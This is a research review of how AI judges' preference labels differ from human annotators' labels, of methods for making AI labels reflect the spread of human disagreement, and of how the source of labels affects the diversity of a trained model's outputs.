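Testing for markdown or length finds only the biases that researchers already suspect. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, searched for unsuspected biases in 27,734 pairs of answers from Community Alignment, PRISM and Chatbot Arena, all with human labels. They trained a small neural network to break the differences between answers into 32 features and had a language model describe each one. Eighteen of the descriptions passed a check on new examples. They then estimated how much each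 feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length and the other features constant.

All three judges (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) favoured answers about concrete structures, traditions and measurable processes, while people slightly favoured flexibility and openness to uncertainty. The judges also favoured empathy and emotion more than people did, by at least seven percentage points, while people were more receptive to talk of personal growth and resilience. Two of the judges favoured refusing harmful requests more than people did, unlike the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested.

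Differences were larger on legal and academic questions from Reddit. GPT-5.1 preferred longer and more formal academic advice, and was less likely to choose legal advice that encouraged people to sue or install surveillance cameras. It agreed with Reddit users on only about 30% of these pairs, compared with about 70% in the main dataset and the 50% expected from random choice. Reddit scores depend on who saw a comment and when, so they may not show which answer people would choose if they saw both side by side.

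Judges also differ from each other. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) investigated why. They asked 21 judges to choose the better answer in 50,013 pairs and, separately, to say which answer had more of each of 87 qualities, such as clarity, detail and correctness. Among the 19 judges without severe position bias, two judges who picked different winners still agreed on 85.9% of these narrower questions. In one pair about home workouts, the 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which answer was better, but all 19 found answer B more specific, and all 18 with a consistent view found answer A more insightful.

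The judges disagreed mainly about which qualities matter most. Cao and colleagues used each judge's choices to estimate how much weight it gave each quality. A judge's weights were nearly the same when estimated from different halves of the data, but the correlation between two judges' weights averaged only 0.61. For example, Gemma-3-27B weighted empathy above correctness, while Gemma-4-31B weighted following instructions above correctness.

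The 85.9% figure probably overstates agreement between judges, because it excludes any quality on which a judge's verdict changed with the order of the answers. Agreement was also much lower on some important qualities, including factual accuracy (64.2%). Seven people who judged 21 disputed pairs showed the same pattern, agreeing on 92.8% of the qualities but only 57.6% of the winners. The sample is small and the researchers chose the pairs, but the result suggests that people often disagree about the winner because their priorities differ. If so, a judge that always weighs the qualities the same way will consistently favour the views of people who share its priorities.

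Cao and colleagues changed those priorities by refitting the weights to each dataset's labels, which raised average agreement with the labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. Each dataset still has a single set of weights, so refitting moves the judge towards the dataset's prevailing preferences and doesn't restore less common ones.

Written principles don't remove this freedom to choose priorities. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) compare annotators to judges in court, who must weigh conflicting principles. For example, a tired user who can't concentrate might ask a chatbot for health advice. The answer should be accurate, refer the user to a doctor and avoid causing alarm, but there may be no answer that is best on all three. An annotator can rank these principles in six ways, and the label doesn't record which ranking they used.

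Buyl and colleagues measured these choices in two safety datasets. They found that human annotators had a great deal of discretion and often used it arbitrarily, going against the principles even when the principles did not conflict. Reward models trained on the human labels closely matched the annotators' priorities. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used without such training, ranked the principles quite differently from people. Bai and colleagues drew one principle at random for each comparison, so the judge did not have to rank them. But with this method every principle is equally likely to be drawn, so a value that appears in five principles counts five times as often as a value that appears in one.

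### When the human annotators change

Human labels also favour the views of the people developers hired. Jha found a gap in MT-Bench similar to the one between experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref. The benchmark's authors and outside experts had judged the same MT-Bench answers. On 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the two groups reached different verdicts 30.5% of the time and chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time.

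Switching between experts and crowdworkers changed the six MultiPref models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points. The labels on individual pairs can change much more. Experts and crowdworkers had opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of all 10,461 pairs, depending on the rule for breaking ties between the two people in each group.

The rate at which an AI judge prefers an answer may fall between the rates of two human groups or outside both. Suppose that on a set of similar pairs, 70% of crowdworkers and 50% of experts prefer answer A, a gap of 20 points. A judge that picks A 60% of the time is 10 points from each group, while one that picks A 90% of the time is 20 points from the crowdworkers and 40 from the experts. When there are only two possible verdicts, a judge whose rate is outside the range between the two groups is always farther from one group than the groups are from each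 other. A judge that always picks A is outside that range unless one group is unanimous for A.

Jha ran three open judges on 2,500 MultiPref pairs and kept those where a judge gave the same verdict in both orders.

| Judge | Agreed with experts | Agreed with crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% |

Over the whole dataset, experts and crowdworkers agreed on 50% to 63% of pairs, depending on the tie-breaking rule. All three judges therefore seem to agree with the experts less often than the crowdworkers do. Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B also seem to agree with the crowdworkers less often than the experts do, whichever rule applies. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, that depends on the rule. The comparison is rough because the judges' figures cover fewer pairs.

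The lean towards crowdworkers is uncertain. It shrank to between 2.2 and 4.3 points when Jha included the pairs on which a judge's verdict depended on the order of the two options, and for two of the judges it could be chance. Jha suggests that the judges may have learned crowdworkers' preferences from their training data, but could not test this. The output format had a much larger effect. One judge changed its verdict on 52.8% of 500 pairs when it had to reply with a single character instead of a structured record.

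### Shared bias across datasets

Separate groups of people may lean in different directions, so mixing their labels cancels some of the bias. Suppose five companies each hire their own annotators, who choose markdown over prose 45%, 50%, 55%, 65% and 70% of the time. A developer who combines the five datasets gets 57%. If all five companies instead use the same AI judge, and it chooses markdown 90% of the time, the combined figure is also 90%, and adding a sixth dataset from that judge would not change it.

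The earlier formula for panels of judges also applies to datasets. Adding more datasets averages out their independent biases but not the biases they share. Using different judges helps only to the extent that their biases differ. Groups of human judges can also share biases if companies recruit them from the same platforms or give them similar instructions.

AI judges share some biases but not others. Four of Soumik's five judges strongly favoured markdown, and all three of Wedgwood and colleagues' judges favoured concreteness. But Soumik's judges differed on length, and *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length bias in three judges and none in a fourth, Skywork. Stronger judges may have smaller biases. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a measure of bias towards padded answers was 0.547 for a very small Qwen model and about 0.13 for the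 much stronger MiniMax.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* also reports that mixing judges from different companies doesn't make their mistakes independent. Hossain and colleagues examined 68 groups of at least five judges and found average error correlations between 0.13 and 0.28. Two judges that differed only in their random training seed had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, so even separately trained copies of one judge made some different mistakes.

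In the closest comparison with people, Kohli found that nine models departed from the majority on the same items more often than people did. But those people came from a single pool, and most of the items concerned the logical relation between two sentences. None of these studies had several separate groups of people and several AI judges label the same preference pairs. AI-labelled datasets therefore plausibly share more bias with each other than human-labelled ones do, but this is unmeasured. A direct test would calculate how far each group and each judge departs from the combined human vote on every pair, then check whether the judges' departures correlate with each other more strongly than the groups' do.

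## Methods for making AI labels follow the human distribution

The tests so far used AI judges without modification. Developers who want their labels to record disagreement can ask a judge to predict how people would vote, train it on real votes, or build the spread of opinion into the reward model. Other methods imitate particular annotators or send some pairs to people for labeling. Most of these methods need several human votes per pair, which few preference datasets contain.

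### Asking how people would vote

A developer can ask a judge what percentage of people would prefer each answer, instead of asking which answer is better. Researchers call the reply a verbalised distribution, and it can serve as a soft label.

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested how well models predict the split in human labels for hate speech, emotions in Reddit comments and preferences in HelpSteer2. The models, with 8 to 671 billion parameters, either stated a percentage or named the most likely human label ten times. The stated percentages came closer to the human shares than the repeated labels did in 92.5% of matched comparisons. The test partly favors stated percentages, because a model that correctly names the most likely label will give the majority's choice all ten times.

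The predictions were still poor for HelpSteer2. Chat models that reasoned step by step misestimated the human share by 0.25 on average. An error of that size could turn a 60/40 split into 85/15, raising the implied reward gap from 0.405 to 1.73, or into 35/65, reversing the majority. The correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was only 0.18. Adding five labelled examples to the prompt increased the average error on HelpSteer2 in every comparison.

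Ni and colleagues also compared chat models with reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. On items where the minority held at least a third of the votes, the RLVR models came closer than the chat models to the human distribution in only 18% of comparisons. Reasoning itself was not the cause, because chat models did better when they reasoned first. On these items in HelpSteer2, their error was 0.272 when they answered at once and 0.202 when they reasoned first, compared with 0.240 for the RLVR models.

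The team looked for a cause by reading 40 cases where DeepSeek-R1, an RLVR model, and its chat counterpart gave different predictions. In 85% of these cases, DeepSeek-R1 assumed that everyone would apply the annotation guidelines in the same way, while the chat model considered people's different backgrounds. These models date from early 2025 or before, so current reasoning models may behave differently.

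A weakness of the test on divided items is that a model could do well by always answering "50%". Because opinion on all these items is close to even, that answer would miss a three-to-two vote by only 0.10, less than any of the language models' average errors on HelpSteer2. Two small models that Ni and colleagues trained on human votes missed by 0.094 and 0.109, about as much as the constant answer would. On randomly chosen HelpSteer2 pairs, the two small models' predictions had almost no correlation with actual disagreement (0.003 and 0.020). Their correlations on hate speech were much higher (0.43 and 0.55), so training on human votes helped there but did not enable them to predict which preference pairs divide people.

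A newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, also predicted the human distribution poorly. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, had it predict how 100 people had labelled each of 3,113 ChaosNLI items. The total variation distance between its predictions and the human votes was about 0.24, three times the distance between the votes of two halves of the same 100 people. The model's stated confidence averaged above 90 out of 100.

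### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Another approach is to have a model answer as one member of the public, repeat the request many times and count the answers. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that this fails even when the prompt gives the right proportions. They asked GPT-4o to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%, and it chose A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to write out the distribution, it gave 70/30. Raising the temperature can't fix this, because on some prompts the model favored one option so strongly that a 70/30 split would have needed a temperature of about 17, and the maximum setting is 2.

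A model can easily repeat a distribution given in its prompt, so their test on 100 Pew survey questions is more informative. In one version, GPT-4o answered each question 100 times, each time as a person with a stated race, sex, age, education, income and party. In the other, it estimated the whole population's answers in a single call. The distance from the real survey results was 0.46 for the simulated people and 0.22 for the single estimate. The simulated people varied too little. When Jang and colleagues asked the same persona the same question 50 times, all 50 answers were identical in 57% of cases.

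GPT-4o's training data may include some of Pew's published results. A new preference pair has no published human votes, so estimates for new pairs could be worse.

The sampling failure gets worse with the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average distance from the requested distribution was 0.20 before that training and 0.54 after it. OLMo 2 is available from every stage of training, and its distance rose from 0.24 to 0.32, then 0.41, and finally 0.44 after the last stage, RLVR.

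Jang and colleagues recovered some variety by changing the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona from call to call. This cut the distance on the survey questions from 0.46 to 0.36, which was still much larger than the distance for the single estimate. A developer who needs individual labels could have the judge state the percentages and use an ordinary program to draw labels at random in those proportions. The labels would then vary properly, but they would still reflect any error in the percentages.

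Correcting a model's labels after sampling them has also brought small gains. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), four models labelled the emotion in each of 2,000 Reddit comments 40 times. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between model and human labels ranged from 0.45 to 0.59, where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. The best correction, which converted a model's rate for each emotion into the expected human rate, reduced the divergence by 12% to 14% for three models and slightly increased it for the fourth.

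A much smaller model trained on human emotion labels scored 0.30 without any correction. The test comments came from the same collection as its training data, which may have improved its score.

### Training a judge on vote shares

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* argues for training on all the annotators' labels instead of the majority's, because *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) regards a model's output probabilities as a natural match for vote shares. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, applied this idea to two small open models acting as judges. Let p be the share of people who gave each verdict, q the judge's probability for it, and r a hard label for the most common verdict. The training loss is

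L = α Σ p log(p/q) − (1 − α) Σ r log q

The first term is the KL divergence between the human label distribution and the judge's. It is zero when the two match, and 0.56 if people split 60/40 and the judge gives 95/5. The second term is the ordinary loss for training on the majority label, which Chen and colleagues kept because it made training more stable. They got the best results with α at about 0.8.

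That compromise underrepresents the minority. The loss is lowest at q = αp + (1 − α)r, so training on a 60/40 vote moves the judge towards 68/32. Used as a soft label, 68/32 gives a reward gap of 0.75, compared with 0.405 for 60/40.

Vote shares from a few annotators are also unreliable, so Chen and colleagues used adversarial training. Before each update, they shifted the human shares, within a fixed distance, to the values that the judge currently fitted worst, and trained the judge on those. The table gives the KL divergence from human verdicts for Qwen2.5-7B, where lower is better.

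| Training | MNLI (sentence logic) | SummEval (summary ratings) | MT-Bench (preferences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 4.94 | 3.36 |
| Majority labels | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Vote shares | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Vote shares with adversarial training | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.68 |

On MNLI, where five people label each item, training on vote shares cut the divergence from the human distribution by almost two-thirds. On MT-Bench, the only preference dataset, it made no difference until the team added adversarial training. A likely reason is that some MT-Bench comparisons have only one human verdict, which gives the same training target as a unanimous vote. Adversarial training keeps the judge from becoming certain on the basis of one vote. The improvement on MT-Bench may therefore come from lower confidence on every pair, not from better predictions of which pairs divide people.

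Training on human ratings can also improve a judge's agreement with people without showing it how much people disagree. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) trained AI judges to rate shopping chatbots, using the rounded average of three people's ratings. The judges' agreement with that average rose in all 12 combinations of model and quality tested, but the average doesn't record how far the three people disagreed.

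### Reward models that predict a spread

An ordinary reward model gives each answer one score, so a narrow gap can mean either that people are divided or that they don't care. Zhang and colleagues built a model that can tell these cases apart. It gives each answer an average reward, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which represents how much people differ about it. The difference between two answers' rewards then follows a bell curve across annotators, with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance

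σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

The correlation ρ accounts for people judging similar answers alike. Zhang and colleagues based it on the share of ties. A reward difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training brings the predicted share of each verdict close to its share among human judgments.

Suppose the average difference between A and B is 0.5:

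| Standard deviation of the difference | Prefer A | Prefer B | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 2% | 48% |
| 2 | 50% | 31% | 19% |

Many people are indifferent in the first row and many disagree in the second, though the average gap is the same.

The team's other model, a five-way classifier, predicts what share of people would give an answer each rating from 1 to 5. Multiplying the predicted shares of 1s and 5s gives a divisiveness score, which is high only when both ratings are likely. The classifier needs individual ratings of single answers, which HelpSteer2 has but MultiPref lacks.

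| Reward model, tested on HelpSteer2 | Detection of strongly split pairs (chance = 0.5) | Accuracy at picking the preferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.482 | 68.3% |
| Mean and variance | 0.582 | 68.4% |
| Five-way classifier | 0.648 | 65.9% |

On MultiPref, the mean-variance model raised the detection score from 0.458 to 0.615. An earlier version of the idea, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, did worse on both datasets. It did not use ties or preference strength, which help distinguish a divided group from an indifferent one.

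The gain is modest. About 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs are strongly split. If a developer used the classifier to flag the 15% of pairs with the highest scores, about 27% of the flags would be correct, compared with 15% for random flags, and nearly three-quarters of the strongly split pairs would go unflagged. These estimates assume that scores follow bell curves of equal width. The test set has only about 75 strongly split pairs, so chance could move each detection score by about 0.07. The mean-variance model's score of 0.58 is therefore barely distinguishable from guessing.

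Zhang and colleagues suggest removing the flagged pairs or treating them differently in training. Removing them would delete the minority's votes along with the majority's, and most of the deleted pairs would not be strongly split. Keeping the flagged pairs helps only if the next step of training uses the predicted variance as well as the average reward.

### Simulating individual annotators

Predicting each member's verdict separately could also reproduce a group's spread of opinion. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 32 trained annotators. Of these, 21 judged helpfulness and 21 judged harmlessness, with ten doing both. Each person compared 100 pairs of answers per task, choosing A, B or neutral. Software recorded how the annotators used the page, and they later watched a replay and explained their choices aloud.

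To simulate an evaluator, the researchers put one to eight of that person's earlier judgments into an AI judge's prompt. The judge first predicted whether the person would have a preference, then which answer they would prefer. The examples came from 40 of the person's judgments, and the researchers tested the judge on the other 60.

Averaged over four AI models and all the prompt designs, accuracy rose from 45.2% to 48.0% on harmlessness and from 49.6% to 51.0% on helpfulness. With the recommended design, which gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight examples with spoken explanations, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 58.1% on harmlessness and from 50.0% to 55.8% on helpfulness. He et al. picked this design after comparing 64 on the same test items, so the gains may be smaller on new items. Records of clicks and reading behaviour usually made the predictions worse.

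Some of the improvement came from information about the person. When the researchers swapped in another evaluator's examples, accuracy was 2.8 percentage points lower on harmlessness and 4.4 points lower on helpfulness. But the method was weak at predicting minority views. Evaluators disagreed with the consensus on 20% to 23% of items, and the simulation predicted their choice on about 36% of those items. Always predicting the consensus would score zero on these items, while random guessing among three options would score 33%. People who often disagreed with others were also harder to simulate. Across all items, the method did not reliably beat always predicting the person's most frequent verdict.

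People who chose "neutral" more often in one task also tended to do so in the other, with a correlation of 0.73 among the ten people who did both. A dataset's tie rate therefore depends partly on who the annotators are. Developers can measure each person's tendency to choose "neutral" from their labels, without simulating anyone.

Demographic descriptions are easier to collect than past judgments, but there is weaker evidence that they work. Jang and colleagues repeated their survey test with personas copied from the real respondents to each question. The distance from the survey results was 0.48, no better than the 0.46 for their standard personas. This fits Occhipinti and colleagues' finding that racial groups differed little on average, since a person's group then reveals little about their verdict. Demographic descriptions and past judgments have not been compared directly, because Jang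 and colleagues measured a population's answers while He and colleagues measured individual choices.

Even past examples may not capture what makes an annotator distinctive. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) describes models trained to imitate how particular annotators explain their labels. An AI judge then guessed which of four annotators each imitation was based on. On a dataset about the logical relation between sentences, the judge did only moderately better than chance, because the annotators often cited the same evidence.

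### Sending some pairs to people

Developers can also keep human disagreement in the data by having people label part of it. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a router, a program that decides which comparisons go to people and which to an AI judge. According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the router chooses a mixture of human and AI labels by predicting how well a reward model would perform after training on each possible mixture. Miranda and colleagues evaluated reward models and best-of-n selection, but did not test whether the benefit carries over to DPO or reinforcement learning.

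Whether such a router protects minority views depends on how developers measure performance. Many benchmarks, including RewardBench, have one correct answer per pair. Suppose a judge always picks the majority answer on pairs that split people 60/40, but picks the minority answer 20% of the time on pairs that split them 95/5. If the majority answer counts as correct, replacing the judge with one random person would cut accuracy from 100% to 60% on the 60/40 pairs and raise it from 80% to 95% on the 95/5 pairs. A router that maximises accuracy would therefore send the 95/5 pairs to humans and leave the 60/40 pairs to the judge, whose labels would omit the preference of the 40%.

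The table shows how much human labelling the 60/40 pairs would need if one random person judges each pair sent to people and the AI judge picks A for the rest.

| Share of 60/40 pairs that people label | Labels for A | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | No limit |
| 20% | 92% | 2.44 |
| 50% | 80% | 1.39 |
| All | 60% | 0.405 |

A few human labels are enough to keep the gap finite, but the data still greatly overstate the majority's lead.

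Some later systems also choose between human and AI raters based on accuracy. The routing prompt in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) uses AI by default and sends a question to people only if it fits a pattern on which lay raters clearly outperform the AI. This suits questions with a right answer, but the AI would normally still judge disputes over taste.

*CropReward* (2026) is a dataset of preferences between cropped photographs. Five AI models judged each of its 106,995 pairs, and their level of agreement determined how many people would judge the pair. People supplied every final label without seeing the models' votes, and another annotator reviewed any pair on which people disagreed. If pairs on which the models agree get fewer annotators, though, the dataset will have the least evidence about human disagreements that the models miss.

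Lail's method aims to reproduce the whole human distribution, so a correctly predicted 60/40 split counts as no error. It separates two reasons for uncertainty about the next human label. People may be divided, or the judge may be wrong about how they divide. More labels can reduce only the second kind of uncertainty, and the method sends items to people only for that reason.

In a test on ChaosNLI, Lail sent 10% of items for one more human label each. Choosing the items with the highest estimated judge ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for choosing those with the highest total uncertainty. Choosing the items with the fewest existing labels worked nearly as well, removing 14.3. The judge was about equally unreliable on every item, so the test couldn't show whether the method can find items on which a judge is especially unreliable.

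Ding and colleagues looked for cases where an AI judge mispredicts a particular person's preferences. The judge uses a person's profile to predict the probability that they prefer one answer to another. Each person gets a score, 1 minus the average squared error of these predictions, and a human label reduces the error on its pair to zero. The errors can't be known before the labels are collected, so Ding and colleagues estimate them from the average prediction of three larger models. If the judge gives 0.4 and the larger models average 0.9, the expected squared error is 0.9 × 0.6² + 0.1 × 0.4² = 0.34, and the pair is a strong candidate for a human label. If all the models mispredict someone's preference in the same way, the expected error looks small and the pair is likely to keep its AI label.

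In one collection of simulated people, the average score was 81.9% with no human labels, and the average for the worst-served tenth was 77.1%. Labelling a random 20% of pairs raised these figures to 85.5% and 81.8%. Labelling the same number of pairs where the expected errors were largest raised them to 90.4% and 87.5%. Routing for accuracy can therefore help people with unusual views if accuracy means matching each person's own choices.

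Maximising the average score still doesn't guarantee that everyone is served. Suppose two people have scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and there is money for one label, which would raise either score to 1. Maximising the average gives the label to the second person, even if the application depends on getting the first person's preferences exactly right. Ding and colleagues prove that weighting groups differently can meet every group's minimum score whenever the budget allows it. They also tested a rule that gives extra weight to poorly served people. When no group had priority, the rule raised the score of the worst-served tenth by only 0.08 to 0.29 percentage points, so nearly all the benefit came from finding the judge's errors.

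The benefit carried over to trained models. When the method prioritised a chosen group and gave extra weight to the poorly served, collecting 20% of the labels produced 75% to 86% of the average improvement in preference prediction expected from collecting them all. However, the preferences in these training experiments came from synthetic personas. To use the method with real people, developers would need a profile of each person and a record of whose preference each label represents.

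## How human and AI labels affect the variety of a trained model's outputs

Labels affect users only through the answers of the model trained on them. A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on human labels and another on AI labels, then compare how varied their answers are. Several studies have done part of this.

### One model trained on three sources of labels

In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), Dubois, Li and colleagues trained one small model, LLaMA 7B, on preference labels from three sources. They wanted to simulate human feedback cheaply, so that researchers could develop training methods without paying annotators each time. The model first learned to follow instructions from 10,000 examples, then wrote pairs of answers to 10,000 more instructions. Crowdworkers provided one set of labels for these pairs, and GPT-4 provided another using a single prompt. The third set came from 13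 simulated annotators, each a different combination of model and prompt, and the team reversed 25% of these annotators' labels at random.

The team trained the model on each set of labels with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Crowdworkers then compared each trained model's answers with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model of the time.

| Source of labels | Annotator variance | Over-optimisation | Human win rate after PPO |
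|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.35 | Yes | 55% |
| GPT-4, one prompt | 0.10 | No | 50% |
| 13 simulated annotators, 25% reversed | 0.43 | Yes | 43% |
| No preference training | – | – | 44% |

Annotator variance is how often one verdict differs from the majority of three others from the same source. GPT-4's verdicts differed from each other far less than people's did, even though GPT-4 agreed with the human majority about as often as another person did (65% for GPT-4, 66% for a person).

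Over-optimisation happens when a model's reward scores keep rising but annotators start to judge its answers less favourably. Dubois and colleagues suspected that variable labels contribute to it by making the reward model less accurate. Randomly reversing labels seemed to be enough to produce it, and it was strongest when the team combined the reversals with the 13 annotators. In this test, each source of labels also judged the resulting models, so the GPT-4 result shows only that GPT-4 kept judging the answers favourably. People might have judged them differently.

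The model trained on human labels had the highest win rate. Each rate has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so that model's lead over the one trained on GPT-4 labels could be from almost nothing to about ten points. The same pool of crowdworkers labelled the training pairs and judged the results, so part of the lead may reflect that group's tastes. The group was probably less varied than the public, because the team kept only the 16 of 34 candidates who agreed with its own labels more than 70% of the time.

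The random reversals imitate the amount of variation in human labels but not its pattern. If a share q of the simulated annotators prefers A, the share of labels for A after the reversals is

0.75q + 0.25(1 − q) = 0.25 + 0.5q

The reversals turn a unanimous pair into a 75/25 split and a 60/40 pair into a 55/45 split. They therefore add the most dissent where the annotators agree, such as on a sum with one right answer, and the added votes don't represent anyone's opinion.

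The variance figure can't distinguish random label reversals from real disagreement. A judge with one fixed verdict on each pair would score 0.33 after 25% of its labels were randomly reversed, close to the human 0.35. A population that is unanimous on 30% of pairs and evenly divided on the other 70% would score exactly 0.35. Random reversals also do little to keep minority answers in a model's output. If 75% of labels favour A, the fitted reward gap is 1.10, and at β = 0.1 a model that started with A and B equally likely would move towards giving A more than 99.99% of the time.

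Answers became longer with both human and simulated feedback. The main comparisons cover win rates and length, not how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ, so the experiment doesn't show whether human or simulated labels preserve more variety.

### Changing whose feedback a model learns from

Differences between people's labels can carry over into a model's answers. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. About three people rated each answer, and their ratings differed in 85.3% of cases, counting differences as small as one point on the five-point scale.

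The team used DPO to train seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on ratings from different groups. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers for toxicity and emotional awareness. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'.

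In each case, the group whose ratings produced the larger improvement had judged the original answers more harshly. Women had rated them more toxic than men did, and liberal and White participants had rated them less emotionally aware. The effects are small, but they show that changing whose opinions are in the labels can change a model's answers.

The team also compared five ways of handling disagreement about toxicity:

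| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Only answers with full agreement | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives. But the amount of data may explain much of the difference between the methods. Across many answers, keeping every rating should record about the same spread of opinion as keeping only the first rater's, but it provides 5,475 ratings instead of 1,761. Requiring full agreement would leave only about 260 answers.

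Average ratings worked nearly as well as individual ones, although an average doesn't record disagreement. Averaging reduces the effect of careless or inconsistent ratings, which may be why it helped. Majority voting should reduce that effect too, but three people using a five-point scale will often have no majority.

All the ratings came from people, so the study doesn't compare human labels with AI labels. The researchers also generated answers at temperature 0, with almost no randomness, so they could not measure variety. A model could get a low toxicity score by giving everyone the same bland answer.

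### Human and AI labels on benchmarks

Benchmark comparisons have tended to favour AI labels. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the 13-billion-parameter model TÜLU 2 on 14 preference datasets and averaged its results over 11 benchmarks. The table shows some of the results.

| Training data | Source of labels | Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | – | 56.8 |
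| UltraFeedback, averaged quality scores | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 61.0 |
| Nectar | AI | 180,099 | 59.2 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 158,530 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 58.0 |
| AlpacaFarm | GPT-4 | 19,465 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm | People | 9,686 | 56.2 |
| Chatbot Arena (2024) | People | 34,269 | 51.5 |

Most of these datasets differ in their prompts, answers and size as well as their labels. The two AlpacaFarm sets are the most similar to each other. The model trained on GPT-4's labels scored 0.7 points higher than the one trained on human labels, but there were twice as many GPT-4 labels, and neither set moved the model far from its starting score.

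The rating method also mattered. In HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, annotators scored qualities such as helpfulness separately, and these scores were then averaged. With this method, HelpSteer's 9,270 pairs did about as well as HH-RLHF's 158,530. Some of UltraFeedback's advantage may therefore come from its rating method rather than its AI judge.

A dataset can also score low because its annotators preferred answers that the benchmark marks down. The 2024 Chatbot Arena data did badly mainly because training on it cut the model's safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. Ivison and colleagues infer that Arena volunteers generally prefer more toxic answers. A developer may have good reasons to reject that preference, but in such cases a dataset scores lower because it records what its annotators wanted. The instruction-following score is biased differently because it includes AlpacaEval, where a GPT-4 model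 judges the answers.

Later comparisons have not settled the question. In Djuhera and colleagues' 2025 study of five open datasets, the AI-rated TuluDPO did better than the human-rated HelpSteer, but the prompts and answers differed there too. Lee and colleagues compared human and AI labels more directly and found that people liked the resulting models about equally well. None of these tests measured the variety of the models' outputs, only their quality.

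### An experiment that would isolate the labels

No published experiment appears to have changed only the source of the labels and then measured output diversity. Such an experiment could work as follows:

1. Start with one model and one set of answer pairs, including many pairs that divide people.
2. Label every pair in several ways: by one randomly chosen person, by a majority of several people, by an AI judge's verdict, and by its probabilities. Add a version of the AI verdicts with enough random reversals to match the variability of the human labels.
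3. Train on each set with the same method and number of labels, repeating the training with different random seeds.
4. Sample many answers to new prompts, sort them by the view they express, and compare the shares with the votes of a new group of people.

The version with random reversals would help separate the effect of noise from that of real opinions. Researchers should also compare models that have moved equally far from the starting model, because consistent labels may change a model faster than mixed ones.

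The result could depend heavily on the penalty β. At β = 0.1, as shown earlier, labels that record a 60/40 split lead to 98.3% A answers, compared with 100% for labels that always favour A. Researchers would need about 175 samples from the 98.3% model to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one B answer. With 16 samples, the chance is only 24%. Researchers who used one strong optimisation setting and a few samples might therefore find no difference between the labels, even if a gentler setting would reveal a large one.

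### How similar released models' answers are

Without such an experiment, most of the evidence comes from finished models. In the study that introduced Infinity-Chat, Jiang and colleagues tested more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail. They sampled 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They used an embedding model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, then compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when the lists are nearly identical and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated.

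Researchers found that language models tend to give similar answers, a convergence they called an "Artificial Hivemind". In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, the answers seemed to form two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

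For comparison, they noted that randomly paired answers from the whole collection had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. But most of those pairs combine answers to different prompts, so they should be much less alike than two answers about time, whoever wrote them.

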